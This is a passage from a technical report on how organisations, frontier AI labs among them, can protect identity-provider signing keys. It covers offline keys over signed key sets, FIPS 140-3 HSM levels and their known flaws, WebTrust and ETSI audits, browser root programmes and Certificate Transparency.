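CAs can do more than the minimum. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, commits in its practice statement, updated in May, to storing its root keys offline (ISRG, 2026). A person in a trusted role must act directly every time a root signs a certificate. It takes several people to physically reach a device holding a CA key, and several to use it. The same applies to backups, which ISRG keeps in HSMs at more than one site.

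Staff manually set the clocks on machines without network access. The Baseline Requirements allow a root certificate's validity period to start no earlier than one day before the root signs it, so a clock that is two days slow could produce a certificate that violates them.

ISRG, by contrast, automates its issuing CAs. Software checks that the applicant controls every name in the request, tests the draft certificate for errors and passes it to an HSM for signature. The customer typically gets the certificate within a few seconds, without any custodian having seen it. ISRG protects this process by controlling changes to the software. Someone other than the requester must review every change to its systems, and nobody who can deploy software may on their own add code to the core CA programs.

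A company's identity provider is much more like these issuing CAs than like the root, and it could adopt nearly all of these controls. The rule about deploying software seems especially useful, because an insider who can change the identity provider's code doesn't need to steal the token-signing key. The altered program can request any signatures the insider wants.

### Why the token-signing key can't be offline

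Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and 50,000 programs, and each person and program renews one token an hour. The identity provider must sign 55,000 tokens an hour, or about 15 a second, day and night. If each person needs tokens for ten applications instead of one, the rate during working hours rises to about 28 a second.

An HSM can easily keep up with that, but people can't. If three custodians had to approve each request and took ten seconds over it, the company would need about 150 trios working at any moment. A signing machine that receives requests and returns signatures over a cable without anyone's involvement is online, even if the cable is short and leads to only one server.

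Signing tokens in daily batches would be risky, and for many applications it would be impossible. Custodians would meet each morning to sign the next day's 1.3 million tokens, which the identity provider would hand out as people and programs asked for them. Each token would be a working credential, so a thief who copied the file of tokens could act as anyone in the company for the day. The custodians would also have to fill in details they can't know yet, such as when the user last logged in. Many applications send a fresh random number with each login request and expect to find it in the token, so their tokens can't be signed in advance.

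Longer-lived tokens would reduce the number of signatures, but not by enough. At one token a day, the company would still need 55,000 signatures a day, and a stolen token would work for a day instead of an hour.

### An offline key above the online one

The root CA's job can still be copied. The published key set changes only when the identity provider changes keys, so an offline key can sign that list, even though it can't sign the tokens. In outline:

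1. Custodians create the offline key in a ceremony, and administrators install its public half in every application.
2. The identity provider's HSM generates a token-signing key and exports the public half.
3. The custodians take this public half to the offline machine, compare its fingerprint with the one the HSM reports, and sign a list that contains it, with a version number and an expiry date.
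4. The identity provider publishes the signed list at the usual web address.
5. Each application downloads the list and checks the signature against the offline public key. It refuses a list that has expired or is older than the last one it accepted.

The signed list corresponds to an issuing CA's certificate, and a token to a website's certificate. The list has an expiry date to prevent replay. Without one, a thief with a retired token-signing key could send an old list to an application that had never seen a newer one, and the application would accept the retired key.

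If each list lasted two weeks, the custodians would have to meet 26 times a year. The operators of the DNS root avoid this problem by signing lists in advance. They keep the root's key-signing key offline and use it mainly to sign the list that contains another key, which Verisign uses every day to sign the root's records. At each quarterly ceremony, the custodians sign a whole quarter's lists, each meant for about ten days, and operators then release them one by one.

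A company could do likewise, but it would have to lock up the unreleased lists. If someone stole the online key in the first week of the quarter, all the remaining lists would still name it, and a thief with copies of them could use them against any application whose traffic he could divert. The company would also be wise to sign an emergency list in advance, containing only a standby key held in a different HSM. Staff could then publish it on a Saturday night without having to find the custodians. An intruder who published it would cause an outage but couldn't forge anything.

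### University federations

Universities have been signing lists of sign-in keys for about twenty years. InCommon, the main research and education federation in the United States, lets students and staff use their university login at other universities, libraries and publishers. It uses SAML, an older sign-in standard in which tokens are called assertions.

A university gives InCommon the web address and public key of its identity provider. InCommon checks that the request comes from the university, adds the details to its metadata file, and signs the file with a closely held federation key. A publisher's administrator installs the matching public key once, when joining. From then on, the publisher's server regularly downloads the metadata, checks its signature and expiry date, and reads the university's key from it. When a student logs in, the server uses that key to check the identity provider's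 assertion. If an intruder alters the metadata on its way to the publisher, the signature check fails.

eduGAIN extends this to around eighty national federations. It collects each federation's signed metadata, checks it, merges the entries and signs the result. Each national operator then downloads the merged file, checks it, takes the entries it wants and signs them again for its own members. A library in Lyon can thus accept a login from Kyoto while knowing only the French federation's key. The drawback is that each new signature replaces the last, so the library can't check for itself what the Japanese federation signed. Someone who stole eduGAIN's key could add a false key for any university, and the library would accept it unless the French operator noticed.

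These federations show that a signed list can work across thousands of organisations, but they are a weaker precedent for keeping the signing key strictly offline. With so many members, at least one changes a key or an address on most working days. The operator must either bring a person to the signing machine each time or let an online HSM sign automatically. Services that supply one signed entry at a time, as InCommon now does, give operators another reason to automate. One company's identity provider changes keys far less often, so an offline key would suit the company better than a federation.

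### OpenID Federation

OpenID Federation applies the same idea to newer sign-in systems, and Italy has adopted it for its national digital identity schemes. A trust anchor sits at the top, an organisation whose public key every participant installs. Besides its token-signing key, each identity provider has a federation key, which it uses to sign statements about itself.

An application that encounters an unfamiliar identity provider first downloads the provider's statement about itself, which names the organisation above it. It then gets a signed statement from that organisation that vouches for the provider's federation key. The application continues upwards through any intermediate organisations until it reaches the trust anchor, and checks every signature and expiry date along the chain. Finally, it obtains the token-signing keys, either from the provider's own statement or from a separate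 key set signed with the federation key.

A company could keep the trust anchor's key offline, since federation keys change rarely and custodians could sign the statements about them in advance. It would then have three tiers of keys (trust anchor, federation and token-signing) and could replace a token-signing key without a ceremony. But this requires the federation key to be easily accessible, and an intruder who obtains it can approve any token-signing key until the trust anchor's statement about the federation key expires. The standard lets the operator decide how long that statement is valid.

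The standard also lets a provider list an ordinary web address for its token-signing keys, with no signature on the key set. The chain then authenticates the address but not the keys an application downloads from it, so it doesn't protect against an intruder on the provider's web server who replaces those keys.

### Internal CAs

For certificates, a company can copy the public CAs almost exactly. It creates an internal root key in a ceremony, uses it to sign certificates for one or two online issuing CAs, and keeps it in a safe. The issuing CAs sign certificates for servers, laptops and programs. No application needs rewriting, because the standard software for encrypted connections already checks the chain of signatures up to a root. Administrators only have to install the root's certificate on the company's machines.

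Using certificates to identify the 50,000 programs in the example could take most of the load off the token-signing key. Only the 5,000 staff would need tokens, at about 1.4 signatures a second. The issuing CA's key would also be online, so part of the risk would move there. However, the root can restrict the names an issuing CA may certify. If an issuing CA may certify only test servers, a thief with its key can't impersonate the payroll system, as long as the applications enforce the restriction.

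An internal root can also sign a certificate for the token-signing key itself. The common format for published key sets can include such certificates, and an application could reject any key without a valid chain to the root. But most applications ignore these certificates, and SAML software often treats a certificate only as a container for a public key.

### What a signed key set stops

Every version of the remedy for tokens has the same weakness. In ordinary company sign-in, most applications accept whatever key set they download without checking any higher signature. The table shows how an application would respond to several kinds of intruder.

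| What the intruder can do | Application that checks the offline signature | Ordinary application |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the published key set | Rejects the false keys | Accepts forged tokens |
| Divert traffic, using a false web certificate | Rejects the false keys | Accepts forged tokens |
| Use the token-signing key | Accepts forged tokens until the key leaves the list | The same |
| Change the application's own sign-in settings | Accepts forged tokens | Accepts forged tokens |

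Suppose a company has 300 applications and wrote 60 of them itself. It can add the check to those 60 fairly easily, but it depends on vendors to add it to the other 240. An intruder who can alter the key set will use one of those 240. The company could place a gateway in front of them that checks the signed list. Anyone who controls the gateway's administrator account could then make all 240 accept any identity, so that account becomes an identity root and needs the same protection as the others.

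The offline key also doesn't help against someone who already has the online key. If an intruder steals a token-signing key on 1 March and the company replaces it on 31 March, the forged tokens pass every check for thirty days, and a frontier lab could lose its model weights in far less time than that. The offline key helps when the company replaces the stolen key. Without it, an intruder who also controls a suitable administrator account can add their own key to the published list and stay for years. Applications that check the offline key's signature on the list stop accepting the intruder's tokens as soon as they load the new version.

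Even this benefit depends on first getting the intruder out of the identity provider, because an intruder who can still send requests to the HSM can use the new key as easily as the old one. If the intruder can replace the HSM's public key on its way to the ceremony, the custodians will sign the intruder's key instead, so they need a fingerprint of the HSM's key that comes from the HSM by a separate route.

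Relying on custodians to meet also makes sign-in less reliable. If illness or a snowstorm stops them from meeting and the last signed list expires, nobody can log in to the applications that check it. A company can reduce that risk by signing the next list well before the old one expires, but the longer a list stays valid, the longer a thief can replay it.

A signed key set still looks worthwhile for a company with many applications of its own or a few very valuable ones. A lab could start with the system that releases its model weights, because it probably controls that system's code and a false key there would do the most harm. The lab would still have to protect the online key by other means, starting with the hardware that holds it.

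## FIPS 140-3 validated hardware: what the certificate shows

A hardware security module (HSM) lets a server use a private key that nobody can copy from the server. It is a small sealed computer, either a card inside the server or a separate box in the rack, with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. The identity provider logs in to the HSM, specifies a key and sends the hash of a token, and the HSM returns a signature. When staff back up a key, the HSM encrypts it so that only another HSM with the right credentials can load it.

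If the company kept the key in a file, an intruder with administrator rights could copy it and forge tokens from anywhere until the company replaced the key. With an HSM, the intruder would have to keep sending requests through the company's server, where the security team has some chance of noticing them.

Buyers can't confirm a cryptographic module's security by looking at it, so they rely on FIPS 140-3, the US standard under which an independent laboratory tests the product. A module can be an HSM, a chip or software, so "validated" in a brochure means little until the buyer knows the security level.

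### The four levels

| Level | Physical protection | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts; software alone can qualify | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role, such as "operator" |
| 3 | A hard case, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover | By named individual |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that erase the keys if anything pierces it | By named individual, with at least two factors |

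Suppose a burglar steals an HSM on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning. At level 2, the burglar can break the seals, probe the circuits and perhaps read the key. The company will discover the theft or damage on Monday, but by then the burglar may have had the key all weekend. At level 3, lifting the cover trips a switch that erases the keys, though a skilled burglar might avoid the switch by drilling through the side of the case. At level 4, a mesh of fine wires typically surrounds the module, and a hole anywhere breaks the circuit.

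Level 4 also requires sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, because attackers sometimes chill memory chips to preserve their contents or disturb the power supply to cause errors they can exploit. At level 3, the maker may instead show by testing that such conditions don't expose the keys.

At FIPS 140-3 level 2, six administrators can share one operator password, and the log then doesn't show which of them acted. Level 3 requires each administrator to log in individually and allows an unencrypted private key to enter or leave the module only under split knowledge. But no level requires a quorum before the HSM signs. Many HSMs offer M-of-N control as an option that someone has to enable.

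Level 3 is probably enough for an HSM in a locked room with guards and cameras, where nobody would have time to drill into it undisturbed. Level 4 is more useful for an HSM in another company's data centre or a backup device that travels between sites.

### From laboratory to certificate

The laboratory first tests whether the module computes each algorithm correctly, which atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* describes as a prerequisite for testing the module itself. The maker must also document the module's source of random numbers. The laboratory then tests one hardware and firmware version in one approved configuration and submits a report. As NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) explains, the laboratory is accredited and independent of the maker, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the programme that reviews the report and issues the certificate.

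NIST also publishes the certificates on its site. The current one for the Go Cryptographic Module, a level 1 software library, expires in November 2031 and applies only "when operated in approved mode". The certificate gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. This is a good reason to generate a key inside the HSM during the ceremony. If staff create it on a laptop and import it, the HSM can't protect any copies left on the laptop.

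An HSM's approved mode is easy to turn off. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) cites a sales engineer at a large HSM maker who said that over 90% of customers who buy HSMs with FIPS mode run them with it off. This is one salesperson's estimate, passed on by a blog, so the true figure could be very different. A company should check its own devices, which is easy to do.

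### What CAs must use

The CA/Browser Forum requires a CA to keep its private key in equipment validated to level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3 or its predecessor, FIPS 140-2. Equipment evaluated under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, is also acceptable if the evaluation reached assurance level 4 of 7 and included "requirements to protect the Private Key and other assets against known threats". Assurance levels measure how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, so assurance level 4 doesn't correspond directly to level 4 of FIPS 140-3.

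The rule applies to online issuing CAs as well as roots, so a company can copy it for its token-signing key.

The Forum's August 2026 text still lists FIPS 140-2, although NIST has retired it. The programme stopped taking new modules for FIPS 140-2 in September 2021, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. Ivezic (2026) reported in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that the remaining certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, the day the report appeared. Existing devices keep working. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases.

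A CA whose HSM was validated under the older FIPS 140-2 still seems to comply, since the Forum asks for a device that "has been validated", not for an active certificate. However, the maker can no longer submit new firmware for validation under FIPS 140-2, as Lawlor (2025) noted in a talk on the programme. Any later security fix will therefore take the device outside its certificate unless the maker validates it under FIPS 140-3. A company buying an HSM now should insist on FIPS 140-3 validation.

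Validation usually takes twelve to eighteen months from submission to certificate, according to 808bits. In September 2025, Lawlor counted 236 modules in process, estimated that the programme had about 15 people, and reported a forecast that the queue would vanish by mid-2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) still had 181 entries on 30 November, but the forecast was partly right. Only 13 of the 172 entries shown were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had been waiting for five weeks or less. Most of the delay now seems to come during the review, as reviewers and laboratories exchange comments. The list includes HSMs from Thales, Entrust, Utimaco, Securosys, IBM and Amazon.

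### Validated devices that leaked their keys

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how chips from the German company Infineon generated RSA keys. According to 808bits, devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates had used the flawed software since at least 2012, and Estonia suspended its national identity cards because of the flaw.

An RSA device makes a key by choosing two large random primes and multiplying them to get *n*. Infineon's software saved time by building each prime from a formula:

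*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of the first 126 primes for a 2048-bit key, and only *k* and *a* are random. The first four primes, whose product is 210, are enough to show the harm. A large prime chosen at random can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. Infineon's primes leave only 12, because 65537 leaves a remainder of 17, and the powers of 17 leave just 12 different remainders before they repeat. Multiplying two powers of 17 gives another power of 17, so the product *n* of two such primes also leaves one of these 12 remainders, and anyone can spot the pattern in the public key.

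With 126 primes instead of four, the pattern is restrictive enough to help an attacker factor *n*. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the device, so its case and sensors can't prevent the attack. The numbers were primes of the right length, so a laboratory checking only for that would have found nothing wrong.

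The CA/Browser Forum now requires CAs to reject customers' keys with this pattern. A company could run the same free test on its own public key during the ceremony, although the test would catch only this flaw.

Two other cases involve ECDSA, a signature scheme that needs a fresh secret number for each signature. Anyone who learns enough about those numbers can compute the private key. In 2019 Yubico found that when some of its FIPS-certified security keys started up, the self-tests that FIPS requires left predictable data in the memory that supplied these numbers. Up to 80 of the 256 bits were predictable. Yubico's ordinary keys, which did not run those tests, were unaffected.

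EUCLEAK, an attack disclosed in 2024, allowed someone with physical access to a chip to recover an ECDSA key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had made this chip too, and the affected products included the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a small HSM. Encryption Consulting notes that FIPS 140-3 adds testing against such non-invasive attacks at its higher levels. That is an improvement, but Common Criteria laboratories have long looked for leaks of this kind, and this one went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 of their evaluations.

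Validation is still useful despite these flaws. Specialists needed years to find them, whereas copying a key from a file takes no special skill. NIST has validated more than 5,000 modules since the programme began, and 808bits, though critical of validation, still considers it a sensible minimum for buyers. To avoid depending on a single maker, a company with a very valuable key could also create two offline keys, on HSMs from different makers, to sign its published key set. If its applications required both signatures, an attacker would need a flaw in each HSM.

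### Newer firmware without a certificate

A certificate covers a specific firmware version, so a device with a security fix may no longer match its certificate. 808bits points out that this gives manufacturers an incentive to keep shipping the old version, because many customers' contracts require an active certificate. In 2019, Yubico had a corrected version of its firmware but couldn't supply replacements until NIST had certified it.

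Suppose an HSM maker releases a fix for a flaw that lets anyone on the network read keys, and the new version won't have a certificate for a year. For an online token-signing key, the company should install the fix, record why, and move to the validated version when it arrives, because a year of exposure to a known attack is much worse than a year without a certificate. The answer is less obvious for an offline root. An attacker on the network can't reach an HSM in a safe, so the custodians can reasonably wait, unless the fix concerns how the device generates keys and they are about to create one.

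Public CAs have less freedom because their auditors and the browser makers expect validated hardware. A CA in this position would be wise to tell both groups before it acts.

### A sound HSM with an intruder at the keyboard

Even with flawless hardware and current firmware, the HSM will sign for anyone who presents valid credentials. The identity provider has to log in without human help whenever the server restarts, so its credentials are usually somewhere on the server. An intruder who controls the server can use them to have the HSM sign a forged token.

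The HSM can't detect a false request because it receives only a hash, and the hash of a forged token looks as random as any other. Sending the whole token wouldn't help much, since the HSM can't check who has really logged in.

Companies buy HSMs partly to control who and what can use a key. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, they don't want every application or administrator on the host to be able to use it. The standard requires a login from level 2 upwards, which provides part of that control. But 808bits notes that the laboratory doesn't test the application calling the module, the access rules around it or the people who hold the operator cards. Validation is therefore evidence that an intruder can't extract the key, but it gives a company very little information about who can request a signature.

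How much an intruder gains from using a key without copying it depends on what the key signs. A single signature from a root key can give the intruder an issuing CA. With a token-signing key, the intruder needs a new signature for each forged token, as the intruder at DigiNotar did for each false website certificate in 2011. But the intruder can also choose the dates inside the token, so somebody with access for one afternoon could sign tokens that become valid months later. Applications that expect a fresh random number in each token would reject these, but others might accept them. After such an intrusion, the company should replace the key even if it is certain that the key never left the HSM.

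An HSM can at least help the company discover the misuse. Many models log or count the signatures they make. If the HSM made 400,003 signatures in a day and the identity provider issued 400,000 tokens, the company should investigate the three extra signatures. The intruder may be able to alter the identity provider's logs to match, so the company should send both sets of logs straight to a separate system.

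### Keys that outlive their algorithms

An HSM can't protect a private key that an attacker can calculate from the public one. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA within weeks (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Public CAs can't use keys this short, since the CA/Browser Forum requires at least 2048 bits. An old internal CA may still have a 1024-bit key, which the company should replace now.

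A large enough quantum computer could compute even a longer RSA or ECDSA private key from its public key, but nobody has built one. In October 2026 NIST published its plan for replacing these algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will discourage the old algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The most sensitive federal systems must switch to new signature algorithms by the end of 2031. As Ivezic points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), using a longer RSA key doesn't extend the 2030 date, which applies to every approved key size.

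NIST's dates don't bind browsers or private companies, but a root created today could last until 2051, after those dates have passed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that past changes of algorithm have taken 10 to 20 years, and that progress depends as much on hardware and software makers as on the organisation itself.

Encrypted data is at risk sooner than signatures, because an attacker can store it today and decrypt it once quantum computers arrive. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key. A company that replaces its token-signing key every year can therefore switch algorithms fairly late, if its applications support the new one. It has less time to switch an internal root, or an offline key whose public half is installed in hundreds of applications.

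Suitable HSMs exist but are scarce. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December. Only 14 covered ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature algorithm, and six of these were for HSMs. Certified software isn't available much sooner. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, released the post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate 19 months later.

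Public CAs can't yet use ML-DSA for website certificates, because the Forum's August text permits only RSA and ECDSA. A company can use it for an internal root as soon as its own machines can check the signatures. Encrypted backups of the root key need equally strong protection. If the company uses RSA to protect the key during a transfer between HSMs, someone who records the transfer could recover the key with a quantum computer. The Forum's rules address this problem by requiring encryption that can withstand attack "for the residual life of the encrypted key or key part".

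Tokens will be harder to change because the new signatures are so large. Regenscheid (2026) lists 384 bytes for an RSA signature with a 3072-bit key, 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 4,595 for the largest. Web tokens encode each three bytes as four characters, so the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up about 3,230 characters. Browsers typically limit a cookie to about 4,096 bytes. If an application keeps its token in a cookie, the smallest signature would leave fewer than 900 bytes for everything else, and the largest wouldn't fit.

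Size hardly matters for a key set that changes a few times a year. A company that plans to sign its key set with two offline keys could make one RSA and the other ML-DSA, so that forging the key set requires breaking both algorithms. NIST warns that such combinations add complexity, cost and some security risks. The extra work seems manageable for the few applications that a company wrote itself and cares most about.

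## Witnesses, WebTrust audits and who enforces them

Accountants check who holds the operator cards for a public CA's HSMs, which a FIPS laboratory doesn't do. CAs take the accountants' reports seriously because browser makers require them and can stop accepting a CA's certificates. A company can easily hire an accountant, but nobody can enforce the audit the way browser makers do unless the company gives someone that power.

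### A ceremony, a day and a year

Schellman's opinion on Starfield's new roots covers only the two days of the ceremony. According to GoDaddy, Schellman also tested the controls over backup copies and over the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to the private keys, but its opinion would still be correct if an employee had stolen the backup HSM in October.

A point-in-time audit shows that suitable controls exist on a particular day. The auditor can confirm that the safe has two locks and that different people hold the two keys, but not that both people were present every time someone opened it. New CAs have no history to examine, so the Baseline Requirements let them start with a point-in-time audit. A full audit must follow within 90 days of their issuing their first publicly trusted certificate.

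A period-of-time audit tests whether the controls worked over several months. AffirmTrust's *Independent Assurance Report* (2024) is a typical example. Deloitte examined twelve CAs, including five roots, that the security company Entrust ran under the AffirmTrust name. The audit covered 1 March 2023 to 29 February 2024, and Deloitte signed its opinion on 21 May 2024. If a control had failed on the first day, anyone relying on the report would have learned of it nearly fifteen months later.

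Each audit period can last at most a year and must begin where the previous one ended. If nobody audits a root for six months, somebody may have copied the key in that time, and no later audit can rule that out. A company should therefore start auditing a new identity root on the day of the key ceremony.

### What the auditor tests and signs

CPA Canada licenses accounting firms to carry out WebTrust audits. The CA's management signs a statement that its controls are effective, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the statement is fair. To form its opinion on AffirmTrust, Deloitte had to learn how the CA managed its keys and certificates, test a selection of transactions, and test whether the controls worked. Auditors read internal procedures, interview the people responsible, watch them work and inspect system settings. For a root key, an auditor might compare the safe's log with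 the camera footage and with the numbers on the tamper-evident bags.

The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. Deloitte warned that AffirmTrust's controls "may not prevent, or detect unauthorised access to systems and information". The auditor judges only whether management's statement is fair "in all material respects", so the opinion can leave out a fault that seems too small to matter to readers. An auditor who finds a more serious fault can issue a qualified opinion, which approves everything except the matter it describes.

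Sampling limits what an auditor can find. Suppose staff opened a safe fifty times in a year and broke the two-person rule once. An auditor who checks ten of the fifty records has a 20% chance of picking the bad one, and must still notice the problem. An offline root that custodians use four times a year is much easier to audit, because the auditor can check every use. Nobody can check every signature by hand for an identity provider that signs 1.3 million tokens a day, so its auditor has to concentrate on the software, the settings and the list of people who can change them.

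The audit criteria also lag behind the rules. An auditor examining a CA's year to 31 January 2026 would have used WebTrust criteria based on the Baseline Requirements as they stood in 2023. Audit reports also omit some known incidents. Rowley (2019), in *Auditor letters and incident reports*, explained that this can happen because the CA broke a browser maker's own rule, which the criteria don't cover, or because the auditor thought the incident unimportant.

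### What a published report reveals

Only reports with a WebTrust seal become public, according to CPA Canada (2024), though a CA can get a seal with a qualified opinion. AffirmTrust's report consists of Deloitte's letter, management's statement, and long tables of serial numbers and fingerprints. Browser makers can use the fingerprints to check that the auditor covered every root they accept. The report lists topics such as key storage, backup and destruction, but doesn't give the number of custodians, the records Deloitte sampled or the results of individual tests.

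Auditors can also write a far more detailed report. The CA/Browser Forum's *Report on Description of its Certification Authority System*, a sample report on an imaginary CA, runs to more than 200 pages, and about twenty of them cover tests of how the CA manages its keys. It is intended only for the CA, its customers and partners, browser makers, auditors and regulators who know the subject well enough. A company auditing its own identity roots should ask for the detailed report, because it wants to find weak points and doesn't need to reassure the public.

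### The European scheme

Many European CAs instead follow standards from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The auditor, usually a certification firm approved by a national accreditation body, certifies that the CA's service meets the standard. A WebTrust accountant gives an opinion on management's statement about a past period, while an ETSI certificate also remains valid for a future period, typically two years, if the CA passes a check in between. Browser makers want evidence about the past, so they require a yearly letter from the ETSI auditor stating the exact period examined.

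Under EU law, national supervisory bodies enforce the European scheme, as do the browser makers. A CA that wants "qualified" status, which gives its certificates special legal standing, must be audited at least every two years, and a supervisory body can withdraw the status.

### Root programmes and recent removals

Auditors can't stop a CA from issuing certificates, but browser makers can make those certificates useless. Under the Chrome Root Program policy (2026), Google accepts a root only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk. If a CA breaks the rules, Google may remove it or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts. Google is also phasing in a 15-year limit on the age of a root's key, which shortens the time a thief could use a copy made at the ceremony.

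On 27 June 2024, five weeks after Deloitte's clean opinion on AffirmTrust, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, including those under the AffirmTrust roots. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had, for example, delayed revoking thousands of certificates that violated the rules. Entrust sold its public certificate business to its competitor Sectigo in early 2025.

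Deloitte and Google judged different things. Deloitte's report covered Entrust's general controls, including key custody, while WebTrust has separate criteria for website certificates. Some of the conduct that angered browser makers also came after the audit period. Nobody accused Entrust of losing a key, so a CA can apparently look after its keys well and still lose browser makers' confidence.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced a similar decision about Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google had lost confidence in both because of "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year. Chrome still accepted certificates they had issued on or before 31 July 2025, which gave websites time to find another CA. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned both CAs that Google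 might remove their roots early if they stopped following its policy.

Some removals are routine. In April 2026, Mozilla retired old roots and separated roots for websites from roots for other uses. Wilson (2026) described these changes as ongoing maintenance in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*.

Browser makers also monitor the auditors. Mozilla has a label in its public bug tracker for auditors who fail to detect or report a CA's faults. A Mozilla manager who signed as Wayne mentioned that Ernst & Young's Hong Kong branch had already been disqualified. An auditor who might lose the right to audit CAs has a reason to be strict with a paying client.

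### Who finds the faults

*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, identified 379 incidents up to February 2019 from more than 1,300 reports, most of them from Mozilla's bug tracker. CAs had reported 67 of the incidents themselves, or 18%. In 52 cases, the researchers concluded that the CA knew the rule and put its own business first. Another 25 incidents concerned audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing. An auditor was the main offender in seven incidents. The study did not record how many incidents auditors had found.

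Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* covers 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Root programmes found 52% of them, outside parties with automated tools found 14%, and the CAs themselves found 9%, so auditors found at most 25%. The blog's author is building a compliance software business, and so benefits if CAs look bad at monitoring themselves. The 9% figure is half the share in Serrano and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because a CA can report a fault that somebody else noticed first.

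The bug tracker contains recent examples of all three. In July 2026, Chrome's root programme told the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that some of its issuing CAs broke the rule that a root in Chrome's list may serve only websites (clopez, 2026, *Firmaprofesional*). A Let's Encrypt employee, aaron (2026), reported that Let's Encrypt's practice statement lacked a sentence that Google had made compulsory in June. GTLSCA, the Taiwanese government's CA for websites, had an audit finding in November 2025 and missed the 72-hour deadline for disclosing it because its staff didn't know the deadline existed.

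Unmitigated Risk's *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal* argues that audits are weak by design. The CA pays the auditor, who wants to keep the client. The auditor checks a sample once a year, while the CA may change its software every day. Many auditors also aren't engineers. DigiNotar had passed its audits before intruders took over its systems in 2011.

However, the public record probably understates what auditors find. Sleevi (2016), in *Misissuance of certificates*, had heard of preliminary audits in which the auditor or the CA found faulty certificates, the CA quietly revoked them and updated its paperwork, and the auditor then approved the CA. If this is common, auditors are better at finding faults than the figures suggest, but their published reports are less informative.

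The record also consists mostly of faults that outsiders can see. In Serrano and colleagues' study, 146 of the 379 incidents were certificates with incorrect fields, and only 11 were break-ins at a CA or one of its partners. A researcher with a scanning program can check every certificate on the web, and will naturally find more of these faults than an accountant who samples sixty, but the researcher can't see who opened a safe. An auditor may be the only outsider who ever checks key custody, and there is hardly any evidence on how often auditors catch lapses in it. An audit of the custodians still seems worthwhile, mainly because people are more careful when they know that someone will compare the logs, but a clean result is only modest evidence that nobody has copied the key.

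### Certificate Transparency

Outsiders can check every certificate because of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Ferry and Valadon (2026), in *Private key leaks*, describe the logs as append-only, meaning that anyone can read them and operators can add entries but can't secretly remove any. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to at least two logs.
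2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser refuses the certificate if it has too few valid timestamps.
5. Website owners, or monitoring services they hire, search the logs for certificates that the owners never requested.

A log prevents secret changes by combining its entries into a single hash. Suppose it contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together, and the results for C and D together. Hashing these two combined hashes gives the top hash, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can use these to calculate the top hash from C and check that it matches the published one. With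 a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. If the operator deletes or alters C, the top hash changes, and anyone who kept the old one can detect it.

A thief with an issuing CA's key therefore has to log a false certificate for the main browsers to accept it, and the website's owner can then find it in the log. Log timestamps also help browser makers enforce a cut-off date such as 31 July 2025, because a dishonest CA can backdate a certificate but can't easily get an old timestamp from an independent log.

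Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. The Croatian CA Fina issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, more than a year after the first was issued. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina, less than 0.00002% of the total. Even a CA this small can endanger a service that millions of people use. Of the major root programmes, only Microsoft's accepted Fina. Microsoft accepts 346 roots, more than any other browser maker, and has made no recorded comment on any of the Observatory's 1,690 incidents.

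Hiring a monitor doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 2024, researchers who tested six monitoring services found 14 potential flaws in their design or software.

A company could keep a similar log, which needn't be public, of changes to its published key set. Its applications would refuse any key without a timestamp from the log, and a team separate from the identity provider's administrators would get an alert for each new entry. There would be only a few entries a year, so the team could ask the custodians about every one. Logging each token would help less, because an intruder who controls the identity provider could log forged tokens along with real ones, and nobody could pick out three false entries among 1.3 million by eye.

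### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

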